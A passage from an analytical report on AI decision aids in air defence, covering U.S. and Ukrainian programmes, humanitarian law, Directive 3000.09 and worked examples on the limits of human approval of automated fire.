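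The plans for AI go beyond combining sensor data. Defense One (2025) obtained industry briefing slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". A year later, Guetlein said the system would need AI to make sense of the data, choose the best weapon for each threat and assess the result (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). Operators would select the degree of automation, from none to full. At full automation, the software would therefore rank threats, assign weapons and fire them. In September he added that a human could be in the loop for every decision in peacetime, with more automation as an attack accelerated. He has defended the programme's secrecy as protection against hackers, which is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the system works.

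The Pentagon's request of September 2026 covers an earlier stage. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a planned "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores. The software would characterise threats and leave the choice of weapons to people or other programs. However, the request allows for fully automated use, so an alert could trigger a weapon without human involvement if the receiving system permitted it.

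The request sets a maximum delay of five seconds, preferably two, between receiving data and displaying results. The only accuracy requirement Peck reports is a significant improvement over existing tools. A buyer would also need to check that the confidence scores are well calibrated, using recorded data with known answers. Such data are plentiful for rocket launches and satellites but scarce for real attacks.

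Sky Map, one of several systems Ukraine is working on, combines radars, thousands of other sensors and video to detect targets, according to The Public's *Ukraine is strengthening its air defences using AI and interceptor drones*. LB.ua reports that more than 100 companies are using battlefield data to train over 80 models for detecting and intercepting aircraft. The ministry's figures of 100% identification and 95% interception are goals, not results.

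The wider plans have moved more slowly than early publicity suggested. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine to close its skies with AI air defense* reported a forecast that the basis of a nationwide autonomous defence could be ready within six months. In June, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, that the armed forces already used AI tools in their command systems, but that a single system making recommendations at every level was still a goal.

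| System | What the software does | Status | Main public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARTLE | Alerts and recommends | Sea trial, 2021 | Ministry and manufacturer |
| SYCOIEA | Ranks and recommends | Sea trial, 2021 | Ministry |
| Guam prototype | Recommends | Laboratory demonstration, 2026 | Manufacturer |
| Golden Dome command system | Meant to rank and recommend, and to fire if operators allow it | First tests, 2026 | Officials, through journalists |
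| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Meant to identify and assess threats | Request to industry, 2026 | Journalist quoting the request |
| Sky Map | Detects | In use | Journalist |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Guides itself to a target that an operator selects | Combat trial, 2026 | Minister |
| Ukrainian unified command system | Meant to recommend | Goal | Official, through a journalist |

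### Why interception rates cannot isolate the software

Defenders stopped more than 90% of Iranian missiles and drones during the war, according to a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America that Fox News obtained. This figure combines the effects of sensors, weapons, crews, jamming and the attackers' choices, so it does not measure the software's contribution.

Calculating an interception rate requires the numbers of detections and interceptions for the same attacks, but Gulf states did not consistently publish both. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only interceptions. The United Arab Emirates published both until 9 March and then only detections, while Kuwait began to publish both on 6 March.

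A rate can also fall while the defence improves. Suppose a defender faces 200 objects before installing new software and 200 after (the numbers are fictional).

| | Drones stopped | Missiles stopped | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 144 of 160 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| After | 92 of 100 (92%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 137 of 200 (68.5%) |

The defence intercepts a larger share of both drones and missiles, but the overall interception rate falls because the attacker sends more missiles. A good TEWA system might also lower this rate by deliberately ignoring drones heading for empty fields.

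Cooper credits the joint air defence network, which he helped to set up, as the main reason Iran's attacks did less damage than intended. But other changes happened at the same time. In the same testimony, he describes about 450 strikes on missile storage and systems and 800 on drone launching units and storage, which must have reduced the number of missiles and drones the network faced. CSIS suggests that Iran's launches may also have declined because its command structure had broken down or because it was saving weapons.

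Ukraine is in the best position to separate these effects. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats* explains that after each large attack, Ukrainian forces review the path of every missile and drone, and where defenders intercepted it or why it got through. NV's *Ukraine boosts air defense, launches digital system to analyze Russian attacks* describes software that helps with this analysis but does not rank threats or fire weapons. If the records also included what a TEWA program recommended at each moment, analysts could check whether it had ranked the most destructive tracks highly. They still could not tell what would have happened if the crew had followed a recommendation they rejected.

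A ministry could answer that with a controlled comparison. Batteries rarely all receive new software at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare batteries that have the software with those still waiting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the interception rate from 80% to 82%, it would need about 6,000 targets in each group. At 300 drones a day across both groups, that would take about 40 days if the outcome of each interception were independent. In practice it would take longer, because drones in the same raid share weather, routes and jamming.

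## What law and policy require of human oversight

A crew that fires at a track must comply with international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, however much software helped it decide. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core duties as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting at an incoming aircraft counts as an attack.

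### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

*Distinction* means attacking only military objectives. A combat aircraft or an incoming missile qualifies, and an airliner normally does not. Under the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The American rule of 1988 used the opposite presumption, labelling every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", though the label alone did not authorise anyone to fire.

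*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A drone has nobody aboard, so the expected harm depends mainly on who might be hit by its wreckage or by an interceptor that misses.

*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out not to be military. What is feasible depends on the time available. A call to air traffic control may be feasible with 80 seconds left but not with 10.

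The law sets no numerical threshold for deciding when to fire, and calculating the average harm cannot replace the duty to verify the target. Suppose a track has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker and a 0.1 probability of being an airliner carrying 150 people. Firing an interceptor that always hits would kill 15 civilians on average, and a commander might accept that risk to protect the ship. But if a 15-second check could tell the two apart and the ship has 15 seconds to spare, the crew must make the check first.

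Because these rules protect civilians rather than a state's own forces, shooting down a friendly jet by mistake is not normally a breach of humanitarian law. Pilots depend instead on rules of engagement and safety policy. Outside armed conflict, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but they keep their right of self-defence.

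The duties fall on people and states, since software cannot hold a legal duty. The protocol requires precautions of those who "plan or decide upon an attack", who may not be at the console. A commander who puts a battery into automatic mode has decided in advance to attack whatever it fires at until someone switches the mode off, and so must be able to foresee what those targets will be. The law doesn't expressly require a person to approve each shot. The dispute is over how far ahead anyone can make these judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of such use.

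### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Its categories depend on who selects the target:

| Arrangement | Category | Approval by senior officials |
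|---|---|---|
| Software ranks and recommends, and an operator selects each target or specific group | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Software selects and engages objects attacking a crewed ship or a staffed base, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Software selects and engages targets in most other uses | Autonomous | Required before development and again before fielding |

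A "specific target group" might be one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a model of aircraft is too general to qualify. An officer who authorises fire at every drone of a certain type is therefore using an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it, even if the officer chose the type carefully.

The exemption for sudden or saturation attacks removes only the senior approvals. The weapon must still allow human judgement, pass testing and legal review, and let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Commanders may not use the weapon for purposes outside the exemption without approval, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

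The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary for the definition and has no specific rule for aircraft with people aboard. Such a rule would help only if the software correctly identified crewed aircraft, and in 2003 a Patriot battery's software classified a crewed British Tornado jet as a missile.

Little is known about how well the senior review works. A Pentagon official confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that nobody had triggered the full process before the 2023 revision. A weapon's classification can also depend on how a force chooses to operate it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, since their hardware could run without an operator.

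The command software may also come from a different programme than the missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right if it can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention. This seems right for a TEWA system in fully automatic mode, because the system chooses the target and the missile only carries out that choice. The definition would exclude advisory programs such as SYCOIEA.

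### Changes to the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still treated the 2023 version as current on 16 September, so the Pentagon had probably not replaced it by then. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

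Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The memo may show where policy is heading, but the directive's requirement seems to remain in force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described it that summer as established policy.

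Liang also reports that a Senate committee approved rules in June that would write the requirement into law. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. The June rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them.

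### The United Nations and Britain

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although a majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries will continue talking until 2028.

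Løvold's newsletter belongs to an organisation that favours new rules, and he blames the United States more than Stanciuc does. They agree on the result, which leaves air-defence crews' legal duties unchanged.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that this involvement can consist of setting a system's operating limits in advance. "Context-appropriate" is about as open as "appropriate" in the American policy. Under either policy, a ship could run its defences automatically during a missile attack, and the hard question is what the crew must be able to know and do at that point.

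### The argument that operators control these systems in name only

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence shows how human control can become a formality. As militaries automated detection, tracking, ranking and weapon assignment, operators were left with the final decision. To make it well, they need to understand how the system works and where it fails, understand the situation outside it, and be able to question its output. Bode and Watts think that speed and complexity often prevent operators from doing these things, and they cite mistaken shootdowns as evidence.

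They also argue that states have treated this diminished role as normal for decades, so it has quietly become a standard for how much control is enough. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 fits that claim, since it makes approval easier for long-accepted defensive uses.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses made a similar argument about AI in targeting generally. Oliverio quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

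One reply is that a ship may be hit in the seconds it takes to wait for careful human judgement. Someone who argues this way accepts most of Bode and Watts's description and disputes only whether it describes a fault. The argument is convincing for a saturation attack but much weaker for the rest of a patrol, when a crew may have far longer to decide, as the crew of the Stark did.

A rule that restricts automatic fire to uncrewed targets protects people in aircraft only as well as the system classifies targets. Defenders of automation also point out that most targets are now uncrewed, as they were in the 2026 war with Iran, but the people in danger are those in aircraft that a system mistakes for missiles or drones, as happened to the Tornado.

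The last counterargument is that human delay also kills people. It did on the Stark and at the Tower 22 base, but neither crew was waiting for someone to approve a recommendation it had already checked. Automatic fire could have stopped the attacks only if someone had switched it on beforehand and accepted the risk to the many harmless aircraft nearby.

Bode and Watts argue persuasively that human approval does not prove human control. Their evidence cannot show how often control fails, because they chose cases in which something had gone wrong.

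### A time budget for eight tracks

Approval can become a formality when an officer has too little time to assess each track. In a fictional example, a track first detected at 40 km and flying at 250 m/s arrives in 160 seconds. The system needs 20 seconds to establish the track and the interceptor needs 60 to reach it, which leaves 80 seconds to decide. If eight tracks appear at once and one officer handles them all, the officer has an average of ten seconds for each.

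Even this figure is generous, because it assumes the last interception happens directly over the defended asset. If the interceptor had to meet its target 10 km from the asset, another 40 seconds would be lost, leaving five seconds per track.

Suppose seven of the tracks are attackers and one is a harmless aircraft, and the software recommends firing at all eight. A careful check is always right but takes 25 seconds, so the officer has time for three. A ten-second check identifies the harmless aircraft 30% of the time and never mistakes an attacker for a harmless aircraft. The officer checks the tracks in random order, and each target gets one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.7.

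The officer could also set limits before the attack. For example, the system might fire without the officer's approval only at low, fast tracks in the seaward sector during the next 20 minutes. Suppose these limits cover six of the seven attackers and exclude the harmless aircraft 90% of the time. The officer then checks any tracks outside these limits.

| Arrangement | Attackers expected to get through | Chance of firing at the harmless aircraft |
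|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot, careful checks | 5.2 | 0 |
| Approval of each shot, ten seconds each | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| Veto, careful checks | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Limits set in advance, careful checks outside them | 2.1 | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same legal form but very different results. An officer who checks carefully never reaches five of the tracks, so most of the attackers get through. If the officer hurries the checks, the harmless aircraft is in slightly more danger than under a veto, even though the officer approves every shot. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from the label "human in the loop" unless they also know the number of tracks and the time available.

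Limits set in advance do best here because the officer has already made some of the decisions and can spend the 80 seconds on the doubtful tracks. But this result depends on the assumption that the limits exclude 90% of harmless aircraft. If an attack had diverted airliners into the seaward sector and the limits excluded only half of them, the chance of firing at the harmless aircraft would be 0.5. An attacker who learned the limits could also stay outside them, leaving the officer more tracks to check.

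More time or more staff can improve the outcome without a change of mode. If another ship reported the radar tracks at 80 km, the officer would have 240 seconds, enough to check all eight carefully. Three officers sharing the tracks could do the same in the original 80 seconds. With three tracks or fewer, one officer has time to check each one, so a ship could require approval for small attacks and switch to preset limits for larger ones. The display would have to make the change of mode obvious, to avoid the confusion reported in the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18.

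### Testing after updates

Directive 3000.09 requires further tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. A weapon that went through senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. Most air-defence weapons used under the exemption never had a senior review, so retesting matters more for them.

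Showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. If a program makes no mistakes on *n* independent harmless tracks, the upper 95% confidence limit for its error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly recommends firing at fewer than one harmless track in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tracks without an error. A ship that follows 300 harmless aircraft a day would need 100 days to collect them, and monthly software updates would restart the count. The practical solution is to replay recorded tracks through each new version, though this cannot show how a crew or a pilot would have reacted to the new recommendations.

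The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram AI systems quickly. Quick changes help when a system has just misclassified a friendly aircraft, but they leave less time to find new errors. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that rewriting the directive quickly could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what protections would accompany any shorter testing. Liang reports that the budget request proposed cutting funding for the Pentagon's operational testing office by two thirds. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in November aimed to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Faster approval may be justified when drones are already killing people, but it strengthens the case for replay testing.

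Changing a setting can affect a system's threat assessments as much as updating its software. In the earlier Bayesian example, changing only the prior moved track A from probably harmless to probably hostile. If a crew can change the prior from a menu, testers should run the recorded tracks at several values across the range the menu allows.

### Logs

Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown because the ship had recorded what its system measured. For a modern TEWA system, they would also need the software version, the prior and thresholds in use, the condition of the IFF equipment, each recommendation, and the time the officer took to respond to it. A log of 40 approvals, each made in two seconds, would be good evidence that the officer was not checking the recommendations.

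Directive 3000.09 requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and, after fielding, any data collection the testing office directs. The Senate's June draft is more specific: it would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Recording near misses is the more valuable addition because navies already investigate shootdowns.

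Logs from learned models are harder to interpret. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. Engineers can at least save the exact inputs and the model version, so investigators can rerun the case and vary one cue at a time.

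### Who answers for thresholds and priors

A firing threshold contains a moral judgement. If wrongly shooting down a harmless aircraft is *k* times as bad as failing to engage an attacker, a system that minimises expected harm should recommend firing only when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds

*k* / (*k* + 1).

For *k* = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and for *k* = 4 it is 0.8. With a prior of 0.2, track A has a probability of 0.78, so the system would recommend firing at it if *k* = 3 and holding fire if *k* = 4. Someone has to choose *k*, and an engineer who sets the default threshold to 0.75 has chosen *k* = 3, whether or not a commander discussed it.

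A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. This is partly right, but an operator with ten seconds to decide cannot fairly be held responsible for a prior that someone else set and the display does not show. The directive assigns testing, training and legal review to specific offices but does not mention priors or firing thresholds.

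A sensible division of responsibility would follow knowledge and authority. Designers would be responsible for the probabilities that describe how aircraft behave, and the service that buys the system would be responsible for testing them. The commander who knows the current situation would be responsible for the prior, the asset priorities and the preset limits, while whoever writes the rules of engagement would be responsible for *k*. The operator would be responsible for how they acted on what the screen showed in the time allowed. This works only if the log records who made each change and when.

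War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a crew's honest mistake or a badly chosen default setting will rarely lead to a criminal conviction. States can still owe compensation for breaches of international law. The United States paid the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

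There are many proposals for human oversight, but much less evidence that the proposed measures prevent mistaken engagements. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026), for example, recommends human verification of lethal actions, after-action reports and independent review boards.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | Crews approved several mistaken shootdowns; no public count of the mistakes that approval prevented | Weak on its own |
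| A person can veto | No public comparison with other modes | Very weak |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Arithmetic and legal reasoning; no public trial | Plausible but untested |
| Warning when IFF or data links are faulty | The Gettysburg's crew did not know its IFF was failing | Fairly good that the problem is real, none on whether a warning solves it |
| Team training | Better teamwork in the last TADMUS experiment, which combined it with a decision aid; investigators blamed poor joint training on the Gettysburg | Moderate |
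| Recording sensor data and actions | The Vincennes tapes corrected the crew's account | Strong for finding causes, indirect for prevention |
| Retesting after each change | Experience with software in general; no public results for TEWA systems | Good in principle |
| Near-miss reports and review boards | Shootdown inquiries found faults that navies could fix | Indirect |

Human approval is the safeguard that policy debates discuss most, but the evidence that it works is among the weakest. A navy could test it by giving trained crews recorded tracks, varying the number of tracks and the time available, and counting how many wrong recommendations officers accept. The results would show how many tracks one officer can handle before they start approving recommendations without really checking them. The navy could then include that limit in its rules for switching modes.
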